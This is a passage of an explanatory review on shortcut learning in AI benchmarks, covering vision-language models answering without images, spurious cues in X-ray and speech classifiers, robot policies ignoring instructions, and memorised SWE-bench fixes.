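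Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model works in a different mode when it behaves as though an image were present, and that in this mode it picks up patterns in the questions that it misses when guessing openly. That is possible, but they tested only one model, and the added instruction also asked it to write down its reasons. A model may simply become more cautious when asked to guess without the image. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified the internal mechanism. Whatever the mechanism, screening by asking for guesses evidently lets through questions that a model can answer without the image.

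Some of the accuracy without images probably comes from familiarity with the benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro did better on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM without images when the prompt named the dataset, which suggests that it had learned patterns in those questions or had seen some of them in training. The prompts in the main experiment also named several of the datasets.

### The text-only model that beat radiologists

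In their most extreme demonstration, Asadi and colleagues used ReXVQA, a benchmark with about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from the benchmark's public training set, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test set, the model beat all the large vision-language models in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that mentioned visual findings and were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

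The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions. But the researchers then trained it on 100,000 examples of how the benchmark's questions are worded and which kinds of option tend to be right. Radiologists have no reason to learn these patterns, and the researchers didn't train the large models on them. The small model would presumably be useless in a hospital, where questions don't come with four answer options in the style of ReXVQA.

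The experiment shows that beating radiologists on ReXVQA is no evidence that a model can read an X-ray, but it can't show that the large models got their scores from the same patterns.

### Does a model ignore the images it gets?

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. Most people could name the colour of a banana without looking, but they would notice if the one in front of them was blue. According to *Mirage Probes* (2026), nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model ignored the image, so researchers have to infer it by comparing answers with and without the image. Asadi and colleagues also say they don't claim that models never use images.

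A filter called B-Clean is meant to isolate the contribution of sight. Each model first answers the whole benchmark without images, and researchers delete every question that any of the models got right. The models then answer the remaining questions with images. On MicroVQA, 240 of the 1,042 questions remained, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Random guessing would score 20% on average.

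The B-Clean filter itself pushes scores down, so GPT-5.1's low score on microscope images doesn't show that it can hardly see them. A model that cannot see anything and always gives the same answer to the same question would get about 200 of 1,000 five-option questions right by luck, with or without images. B-Clean would delete exactly those 200, and the model would score 0% on the remaining 800.

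GPT-5.1 is partly in the same position. Its answers without images were wrong on all 240 surviving questions, because the researchers deleted any question it got right without the image. When an image gives it no new information, it will often repeat the same wrong answer. Suppose the image leads it to the right answer on 10% of the questions, it repeats its earlier answer on 60%, and it picks at random on the other 30%. It would then score 10% + 0% + 6% = 16%, which is close to its actual score of 37 out of 240. A score below chance therefore doesn't mean that the images made the model worse. With so few questions, luck may also have played a part, since random guessing would give about 48 correct answers.

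B-Clean also deletes many good questions. Even if every question required its image, at least one of three models guessing independently among five options would answer correctly on 49% of them (1 − 0.8³). So although B-Clean deleted 77% of MicroVQA's questions, this does not mean that all of those questions are defective.

The counts also suggest that the three models were mostly right about different questions. If their successes had been independent, about 219 questions would have survived, and 240 did. If the wording had instead revealed the answers to the same quarter of the questions to all three models, and they had guessed the rest, their average score without images would still have been 40%, but about 400 questions would have survived. So the text of this benchmark seems to improve the models' odds a little on many questions rather than reveal the answers to a particular set.

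Questions with a wrong or ambiguous official answer are also more likely to survive, because models tend to miss them with or without the image. Yuan and colleagues found 695 questions that all 12 models got wrong even with the images, and human reviewers confirmed that 27.8% of them were faulty.

Results on MMMU-Pro are good evidence that models use images. The filter left 428 questions that no model had answered correctly from the text alone, and with images the models got 67–73% of them right. They scored this high despite the downward bias, so the images must have helped a great deal.

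Asadi and colleagues warn that B-Clean scores are meaningful only for comparing the models used in the filtering, and they stress that rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. Both changes involved GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ended up about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten apart on MedXpertQA-MM. Sampling error could easily produce differences that small. Yuan and colleagues averaged over 40 answers instead of deleting a question after one lucky guess. They also removed very easy and faulty questions, which left 31% of the original pool. Scores fell by about a fifth, but the ranking of 27 models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.98). On this evidence, questions that don't need their image inflate scores more than they change rankings.

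### Images that contradict what the model knows

A more direct way to test whether a model uses an image is to change the image so that the usual answer is wrong. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of familiar things. They gave animals an extra leg and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and they altered flags, chessboards and optical illusions. They asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

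The main test included five models, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. All five scored 100% on a small set of unaltered images. On the altered images they averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers would have been right for the familiar version. On the animals with an extra leg they averaged 2.12%. Asking the models to double-check or to rely only on the image made little difference.

The image encoders apparently captured the number of legs, but the rest of the model didn't use that information. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoders' output, and it identified the number correctly 95% of the time. When the researchers removed the background, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, which suggests that a familiar scene helps trigger the familiar answer.

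Parts of this benchmark are hard for people too, who scored from about 45% to 96% under time pressure. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison with 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images. Most of the images have only a small number of things to count, because models count large numbers badly whatever the image shows.

| | Ordinary images | Altered images |
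|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Not listed here | 64.6% |

The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered images and another wrong number for 11.4%, so the usual number accounted for 77% of their errors. If they were simply bad at counting, their errors should have been more spread out. They also overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. For example, they were far more likely to report the usual number when an animal had lost a leg than when it had gained a tail.

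The human figures slightly overstate how well individuals do, because each one comes from a majority vote among 25 people. The models mostly ran with their reasoning mode off, but turning it on for four of them raised accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 points on average. Warning the models that some images might be altered raised the average for all 16 from 49.5% to 53.8%.

Alzahrani and colleagues also replaced specific names in the questions with general ones, such as "animal" for "parrot", and the results hardly changed. The models must have recognised the parrot from the image and then recalled how many legs parrots have. This is subtler than answering from the wording, because the model still needs to see what the animal is. If the tester removed the image and asked about "this animal", the model would not know which animal was meant, so the question would seem to test vision properly.

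Some newer models still do badly on the benchmark by Vo and colleagues. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored between 4.6% and 39.9% on the animal items, depending on the set-up.

In *SABRE*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a new test with images such as a laboratory where a toaster stands in place of a microscope. Six recent models averaged 22.6%. But the researchers had kept only items that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong in an earlier round, so this score has the same kind of downward bias as B-Clean. It shows that such failures are still easy to find, but not how common they are.

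### Do larger models rely less on text?

The evidence on model size is mixed. In the CHIMERA experiments, Chi and colleagues asked 15 open models to identify things in Wikipedia diagrams, first with the diagram and then with a blank image. They had already discarded questions that a model could answer without the diagram, but some models still did nearly as well with the blank image. They estimate the overall effect of wording at about 15%. Larger models relied on wording less. The largest Qwen2.5-VL model, with 72 billion weights, scored lower on blank images than the smallest, with 3 billion. It may have depended more on the diagram, or it may just have been less willing to guess.

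Vo and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they altered familiar images. In two model families, including Qwen2.5-VL, larger models gave the usual answer about 1.26 times as often as smaller ones. The two results are compatible, because a larger model may depend less on quirks of wording while having firmer knowledge of what familiar things look like. In the newer families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, larger models usually did better on altered images, although Gemma-3 got worse with size. The evidence doesn't support assuming that scale alone will solve the problem or that it always makes it worse.

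CHIMERA also contains a less convincing argument about stored knowledge. The models scored 80.6% at identifying things in the diagrams, but about 86% on questions about relations, background knowledge and reasoning. Chi and colleagues argue that identification is the simplest step, so the higher scores on the rest must come partly from recall. But identification was still the hardest task, by about 2 points, when the models received the diagrams' content as sentences. About a third of the nearly 6-point gap therefore has nothing to do with sight. The paper is also inconsistent about model size, describing recall as weaker in larger models in one passage and more pronounced in them in another.

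### Where sight stands now

Some newer tests leave much less room for guessing. Singla and colleagues took questions about 540 images from existing benchmarks, including AI2D, and generated new ones. Six small open models answered 40–69% of the original questions correctly with the images and only 5–9% without them. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so most of these questions evidently did not list options. Much of the accuracy that models retain without images on other benchmarks may therefore depend on multiple choice, although these six models probably also scored low because they are weak.

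*ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) checked 32,688 questions about multiple images from 19 benchmarks and found that the text alone was enough to answer only 3.0%. Another 21.2% could be answered with just one of the images, even though most of the benchmarks were supposed to test whether a model can combine several. Removing all the images wouldn't reveal this shortcut, because it depends on seeing one of them.

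*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) is one of the best current measures of what models understand from images when the text offers little help. It contains 522 questions about photographs and short videos that people can answer without special training, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars or why a person stopped running after a bus. The models have to write their own answers, and an AI judge marks each against a list of required points.

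The best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, while people scored 93.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 41.6%. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, and most of its correct answers were to questions with two possible answers. So its 53.6% depends mostly on the images and videos, unlike many scores on older benchmarks.

People do outperform the models, but the way the questions were selected somewhat favors people. Guo and colleagues accepted a question only if all its human reviewers agreed on the answer, which kept out questions that divide people, and they discarded about 85% of the questions their annotators wrote. They also rejected any question that a sharper view of the image would settle, so the test doesn't measure eyesight alone. Still, when they sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause, they traced 53% to misreading something visible,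 such as an object's size or which way a person was facing. Another 41% came from wrong inferences about things the image implied but did not show, and only 5% from faulty reasoning about facts the model had right.

Models are improving quickly on this test. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 30.0%, which is 23.6 points below GPT-6 Astra.

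## Accidental cues in place of the intended signal: scans, voices and robots

A model may rely on a shortcut in the input, such as the rulers in the photographs of skin tumours, instead of prior knowledge. Such a cue works as long as it happens to appear alongside the right answer. Models pick up these cues because of how training adjusts their weights, which a small calculation can show.

### How one cue crowds out another

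Suppose a program has to learn to tell chest X-rays of sick patients from those of healthy ones. Sick lungs show a faint shadow. The sick patients' X-rays also all come from one hospital, which prints a bold letter in the corner, and the healthy patients' hospital prints a different letter. Either cue is enough to get every training example right. The model adds up its evidence for the correct label as

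m = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂

where c₁ is the strength of the letter, c₂ is the strength of the shadow, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. It gives the correct label a probability of s(m), where s is the same logistic function as in item response theory. Say the letter is three times as conspicuous as the shadow, so c₁ = 3 and c₂ = 1. With the usual penalty, −ln s(m), each training step changes each weight in proportion to

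cᵢ · (1 − s(m))

The second factor is the error the model still makes. Both weights start at zero, so the error starts at 0.5. The letter's weight grows three times as fast as the shadow's, and because the letter is also three times as strong, it contributes nine times as much to m. When m reaches 5, 4.5 of it comes from the letter and 0.5 from the shadow.

The model now gives the correct label a probability of 0.993. The error has shrunk to 0.007, so both weights change about 75 times more slowly than at the start. The shadow would have reached 5 by itself in ten times as many steps, but the letter has left hardly any error to increase the shadow's weight.

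At a hospital that prints no letters, only the shadow contributes to m, so m is 0.5 and the probability of the correct label drops to 0.62. If the new hospital prints the letter that used to mean "healthy", m becomes 0.5 − 4.5 = −4 for a sick patient, and the probability drops to 0.02.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. The gradient is the signal that determines how training changes each weight. To demonstrate the effect, researchers altered the light intensity of cat and dog photographs so that it indicated which animal was shown. The network learned to use the light intensity and neglected whiskers and body shape, which were still in the pictures.

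*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of the effect for a simplified neural network with two linked features. Making the stronger feature stronger still lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. In one of the paper's examples, a network had to separate two groups of points on a plane. When this required a curved line, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the groups were shifted slightly so that a straight line was enough, it used only the horizontal position. Longer training and the standard remedies for overfitting didn't change this, but a penalty on large outputs did, because it keeps the first feature from growing so strong that no error is left.

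A cue can dominate for reasons other than its strength. In the cat and dog example, the deciding factor was how often the cue appeared. *Modality Competition* (2022) analyses networks that learn from several kinds of input at once, such as images and text, and finds that the kind that best matches the network's random starting weights dominates. The network may never learn the other kinds.

### Why an ordinary test misses it

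Developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing. This guards against memorising individual examples, but both parts still contain the same accidental patterns. If a letter appears on 98% of the sick patients' X-rays and 2% of the others, it will appear at about the same rates in the training and test data. A model that relies only on the letter would score about 98% on the test. At a hospital that prints the letter on every X-ray, it would classify every patient as sick. Collecting more test images from the same two hospitals would only make the estimate of the model's 98% score more precise.

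The best-known machine example is a program that recognised horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019) examined two image classifiers that did very well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. They computed heat maps of the pixels that contributed most to each decision. For some horse pictures, the older type of classifier relied mainly on the lower left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

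When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the first classifier's heat maps automatically, they found that it recognised some horses by the tag and others by the horse and rider, or by the wooden hurdles of a riding course. The second classifier, a neural network, looked at the horse and rider even in the tagged pictures. But from the same grouping, the researchers found that it partly recognised aeroplanes by the plain blue strips that software had added to make the pictures square, which they had missed when they went through the heat maps by eye.

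### Scans from the wrong hospital

Something close to the two-hospital example happened in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Several groups reported programs that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive and negative cases from separate sources, so any difference between the sources also separated sick from healthy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a dataset the same way, combining 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital.

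DeGrave and colleagues' network did very well on held-back images from this dataset but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Heat maps often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, because their style differed between the sources. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative X-ray shifted the network's output far more than swapping random patches of the same size.

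In the same study, a network trained on the Spanish data, where both positive and negative cases came from one region, also did badly on the other dataset, so drawing cases from similar places was not enough to make it generalise. Testing at a new hospital can also miss shortcuts, because some of them work there too. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative cases in both datasets, and networks could tell a patient's sex from an X-ray in either. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. This is a plausible judgement, but they did not measure how much of the surviving half came from shortcuts.

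A more targeted check is to train a detector for one accidental property and see whether it can separate the sick from the healthy. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* did this for COVID-19 X-rays. Image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, which computer scientists compiled, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of those three, BIMCV, also supplied the Spanish positive cases that DeGrave and colleagues combined with negatives from another collection. A dataset can evidently pass a check for particular cues and still be part of a combined dataset that contains a shortcut.

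### Models trained without labels

In these examples, the shortcut predicted a label, such as "horse" or "COVID-19". Many image models now learn without such labels, for instance by matching pictures to their captions, and other developers build specialised programs on top of them. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found shortcuts in models trained without labels too.

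Researchers built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images. The classifier's overall accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over sick and healthy patients. It made no mistakes on the X-rays from the American hospital, which were all negative. On the mixed collection from papers and websites, it detected about 90% of the COVID-19 cases but wrongly flagged 40% of the other patients. PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar because both had text printed on them, and the classifier inherited this flaw.

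PubMedCLIP is a specialised version of CLIP, a widely used model that also gives a lot of weight to text. CLIP judged two pictures of garbage trucks to be similar because of a logo in the corner, whereas two models trained by other methods relied on the trucks. All three models were given the same pictures, so the choice of cue must have come from the model. CLIP learns to find the right caption for a picture, and text in the picture helps with that. The other two models were trained to recognise different crops of the same photograph, but on pictures of people holding fish, they relied on the people rather than the fish.

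The damage was moderate in these tests. When Kauffmann and colleagues put the logo on every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. The bigger worry is that many programs could inherit the same flaw. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, describes models such as CLIP as a single point of failure.

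A shortcut can fail even when the data get better. Kauffmann and colleagues built a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which flags a product if its image differs too much from images of defect-free ones. The detector relied partly on fine-grained noise in the images. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which smooths out this noise, the share of defective products it missed rose from 4% to 26%.

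### Diagnosing illness from silence

Researchers hope to detect illnesses such as dementia and depression from a person's voice. Much of the dementia work uses the Pitt corpus, recordings in which people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy people describe a picture. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) cut out all the speech, joined the silent stretches and trained a classifier on them. It distinguished patients from healthy people with 98.9% accuracy, slightly better than the 97.2% it reached with the full recordings.

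The classifier had no information about the length of the pauses, which may be longer in people with dementia. It received at most the first 35 seconds of joined silence from each recording. In another test, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier only on the voices of the people being examined and then gave it only the interviewer's voice. It still got 83.1% right. Interviewers may speak differently to patients, but the same test on a Mandarin dataset gave 64.1%.

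The likely cause was background noise that differed between the two groups' recordings. After Liu and colleagues removed steady noise and evened out the volume, accuracy on silence fell from 98.9% to 63.1%. Accuracy on the full recordings fell from 97.2% to 82%, about what the same method achieves on other datasets. The cleaning hardly changed the results on full Mandarin recordings (81% before and 80.7% after), so it probably had not removed useful information about speech. This suggests that the voice does contain signs of the illness, but that the noise had added about 15 percentage points to accuracy on the full recordings.

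*All I Hear is Noise?*, a 2026 audit by Jouaiti and Ma, extended this check to five other collections. They compared full recordings with their silent parts and with their first second alone, before and after removing noise. In TORGO, a collection of slurred and normal speech, 85% of the recordings contain no speech in the first second.

The UCLASS collection gives the clearest evidence about recording conditions because everyone in it stutters. Jouaiti and Ma therefore had the classifier predict where each recording was made. The table gives the F1 scores for features from the speech network wav2vec 2.0. F1 combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its predictions that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

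| Collection and task | Full | Silence | Full, noise removed | Silence, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLASS (recording site) | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| TORGO (slurred speech) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ (depression) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Neurovoz (Parkinson's disease) | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL (Parkinson's disease) | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

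Silence was slightly more useful than the full recordings for identifying the recording site, but much less useful than the full recordings with the noise removed. TORGO shows the same pattern for illness, which suggests that the healthy and ill speakers' recordings differ in their background sound. In MDVR-KCL, by contrast, the silent parts were of little use, as one would expect if the classifier was detecting the disease from the voice.

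The evidence for depression is weaker than it looks. About 76% of the people in DAIC-WOZ are not depressed, so a program that always answered "not depressed" would get an F1 of about 0.66 on a group with that mix. The audit's scores for this collection range from 0.60 to 0.75, so the classifier learned little from either speech or silence. The scores for the first second and the full interview are also identical in five of six comparisons, which may indicate a processing error.

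The small number of test speakers is another problem. The audit tested on about a fifth of TORGO's 15 speakers, or three people. With a different set of sound features, the score for silence in MDVR-KCL rose from 0.52 to 0.87 after noise removal. Removing noise can't add information about Parkinson's disease, and there were only about seven test speakers, so the jump is probably due to chance. The "silence" may also contain some speech, since the speech-detection software could miss slurred or very quiet words.

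The most important features in TORGO were related to loudness, which depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. Jouaiti and Ma equalised the loudness, but the classifier still scored 0.92 on silence, so it must have used other cues. They say they have not identified the sources of these cues and do not claim that the cues account for all of the performance. A classifier that can succeed on silence does not necessarily rely on the background when it also has speech, just as a vision-language model that can guess an answer without the image may still use the image when it has one.

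General-purpose audio models use a different shortcut, relying on the words instead of the sound. In the VoxParadox benchmark, a young voice says "I am an elderly adult", or three overlapping voices say that only one person is speaking. Twelve models gave the answer matching the sound only 6–31% of the time and the answer matching the words 64% of the time. A test made of ordinary recordings would not reveal this problem, because the words in them seldom contradict the voice.

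### Robots that ignore their instructions

VoxParadox is described in Xie and Alanwar (2026), *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, a paper from the Technical University of Munich that also reports new experiments on robots. These are among the clearest demonstrations of how a shortcut depends on the training data. (The paper also sets images against text in vision-language models.)

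The robots are simulated arms controlled by a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Xie and Alanwar used three sets of tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks start from the same scene, so the model needs the instruction to identify the task. In LIBERO-Object, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so a model can identify the task from the layout. In LIBERO-Spatial, the goal is always the same and only the starting positions differ, so the model doesn't need the instruction there either.

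In an ordinary test, the robot receives the scene's usual instruction, so a robot that reads the instruction behaves the same as one that recognises the layout. Xie and Alanwar kept the starting scene of one task but gave the robot the instruction for another task that was also possible there. Software then checked whether the robot had completed the instructed task, the scene's usual task or neither.

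The first model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed the instructed task in 97% of these trials in LIBERO-Goal. In LIBERO-Object it did so in only 0–1%, and instead completed the scene's usual task in 97–100%. Replacing the instruction with gibberish made no difference to its success there. A single model trained on LIBERO's task sets together scored 98% on LIBERO-Goal and 0% on LIBERO-Object, so separate training does not explain the difference.

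A second model, π0.5, behaved differently.

| Test | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, swapped instruction: did the instructed task | 97% | 97% |
| Object, swapped instruction: did the instructed task | 0–1% | 28% |
| Object, swapped instruction: did the scene's usual task | 97–100% | 30% |
| Object, swapped instruction: did neither | 3% or less | 42% |
| Object, unreadable instruction: success | 97–100% | 62–72% |
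| Spatial, unreadable instruction: success | 61–64% | 76–79% |

π0.5 had not dropped the instruction in LIBERO-Object, but it had not learned to put it ahead of the layout either. When the two conflicted, it often failed to complete any task. Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference to the way the two models were trained. That may be right, but the models also differ in design, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

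### The coloured square that the robot never learned

The simplest explanation for these results is that a model ignores any input that adds no information beyond its other inputs. This fits LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Object well. It fits LIBERO-Spatial less well, because OpenVLA-OFT failed more than a third of the time there without the instruction, even though the instruction is just as unnecessary.

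Xie and Alanwar tested the account directly by adding a shortcut to the training data. They trained the base OpenVLA model on 428 demonstrations from LIBERO-Goal, where robots normally need the instruction. They painted a square an eighth of the image's width in one corner of every training image, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks, so that the colour alone identified the task. For comparison, they trained a second copy without the square. If a model ignores whatever it can do without, the first copy should have come to rely on the square and stopped following instructions, as OpenVLA-OFT had in LIBERO-Object.

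The copy trained with squares did not rely on them. When the instruction was swapped but the square still indicated the scene's usual task, it followed the instruction in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for the copy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable and the square was the only usable guide, it completed the task the square indicated in only 7–8% of trials, compared with 3–6% for the other copy. Removing the square or changing its colour shifted no result by more than 5 percentage points.

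So a cue can be conspicuous and perfectly reliable, appear in every training image, and still not become a shortcut. Xie and Alanwar's explanation is that the base model had already learned to use instructions, which gave the instructions a head start. This agrees with the calculation about the two hospitals. If the model there could already read the shadow well enough before training for the shadow to contribute 5 to m, the letter would contribute about 0.6 instead of 4.5 after the same amount of training. In LIBERO-Object, the layout would have the head start, because the part of the model that processes images can already represent objects and their positions.

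If this is correct, nobody can predict from the training data alone which shortcut a model will learn. A flawed dataset could ruin a model that lacks the intended ability without harming one that already has it. Removing a shortcut's advantage in the data may also not be enough if the model already strongly tends to use that shortcut.

Xie and Alanwar did not train a copy of the model with the square but no readable instructions, so it is unclear whether this kind of training could have taught the model to use the square. The training adjusted only a limited set of added weights for 15,005 steps, and random cropping sometimes cut off part of the square. If a copy without instructions did learn the colours, competition from the instructions would be the likely reason that the original didn't. If the copy also failed, we could learn little from the square about how models choose between cues.

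## Recall, guessing and search in place of reasoning

A model can answer a reasoning problem correctly without the reasoning that the problem is supposed to test, because most benchmarks mark only the final answer. This can happen even though such problems usually contain no stray clue to the answer, such as a hospital letter or a coloured square.

Suppose a rectangle has a perimeter of 34 metres and an area of 60 square metres, and the task is to find its longer side. Its length and width add up to 17 and multiply to 60, so they are the roots of x² − 17x + 60 = 0. The quadratic formula gives (17 ± √49)/2, or 12 and 5, so the answer is 12 metres.

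A model can get to 12 in at least four other ways. It may repeat the answer to this question from its training data. It may copy the steps from a similar problem in that data, starting by halving the perimeter. It may guess pairs of whole numbers that add up to 17 and check them until it reaches 12 × 5. Or it may write a program that tries every length from 8.5 to 17 metres, a millimetre at a time, and prints the one that gives the right area.

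These methods all earn full marks, but they fail on different variations of the problem. If the area is 61, the longer side is (17 + √45)/2, or about 11.854 metres. If the 34 metres is instead a fence around three sides of a field, with a wall along the fourth, two fields have an area of 60, one 2 by 30 metres and the other 15 by 4.

| Method | Original problem | Area of 61 | Wall on one side |
|---|---|---|---|
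| Remembering the question | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Copying a similar solution | Right | Right | Wrong, still halves 34 |
| Guessing whole numbers | Right | Finds nothing | May stop after one field |
| Searching by program | Right | Right to three decimals | Finds both |
| Deriving the answer | Right | Right | Right |

A model that remembers a question can answer it without understanding it, but guessing and searching require some understanding because the model has to turn the words into conditions it can check.

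### Coding tasks that models remember

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the project's code, and its fix has to pass tests the model cannot see. The original human fixes are public, so they can end up in training data. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons.

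Many tests reject good solutions. Engineers audited 138 tasks that the o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests fail any fix that does not include a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the bug report.

The other reason is memorization. In some cases, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the human-written fix or the exact wording of the task. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID.

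This kind of recall is easier to spot when a flawed test requires a name that the task doesn't state, because skill alone will rarely produce that name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required an edit_only parameter, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which later version of the software had introduced that parameter.

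OpenAI concludes that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. That is plausible for the most recent gains, which took the best score from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but less convincing for the whole score, since 31 tasks are only about 6% of the benchmark. To find memorised fixes, OpenAI used another model, which had the answers, to question each model for up to 15 turns. This shows that the models had memorised some fixes, but not how often they used them during the test.

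A coding model may not need to remember the fix if it can look it up. To prevent this, the research group Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes all code history from after the original bug report, as its *SWE-bench Verified* explains.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after another audit found that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of the top score must come from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have overly lenient tests, and in others a model would have to guess or remember an unstated requirement.

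### Familiar problems with small changes

A model that copies a similar solution should make mistakes when a small change makes the usual steps wrong. The best-known test of this is in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models did somewhat worse on the new versions.

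The drops were much larger when the researchers added an irrelevant detail. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and a small Llama model subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Details like this cut the accuracy of one small model, Phi-3-mini, by more than 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

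The results with new numbers support that only weakly. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, and accounting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. Models without a significant change may still have been affected, because 100 original problems are too few to reveal a small drop. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the effect of irrelevant details, which had caused the largest drops.

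Better models seem to be harder to distract. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the same 100 problems in seven ways and gave them to four models, all now outdated. Gemini 2.5 Flash coped well with irrelevant sentences and padding, while GPT-4o-mini did not. But all four did badly on problems with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out that there was none. This is consistent with applying familiar steps without checking whether they make sense. All four also failed when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, but a model that follows a misleading instruction may be too obedient rather than bad at maths.

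### Walking to the car wash

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. In one follow-up, only five of 53 models consistently got this right. Most errands at that distance are best done on foot, and the models that got it wrong apparently answered as if this were one of them.

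Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly seven open models preferred "walk" to "drive" for trips to a car wash and a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The preference for walking faded with distance along much the same curve for both destinations. The car wash only shifted the curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would prefer driving to the car wash at any distance.

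The models added the requirement to the distance, as in the compensatory formula from item response theory, when the requirement should have overruled the distance. Six of the seven recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving only at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly recommended driving, but only because it barely favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

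A right answer to such a question is therefore weak evidence that the model identified the requirement. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement, such as changing "couch" to "lamp" so that the object is light enough to carry. They define selectivity as how often a model takes the precaution when it is needed minus how often it does so when it isn't. A model that always took the precaution would correctly answer every question where it was needed, but its selectivity would be zero.

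Claude Opus 4.6 took the precaution every time it was needed, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't, so its selectivity was 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.88, about the same as the human raters' 0.87. The human score is slightly inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the pairs.

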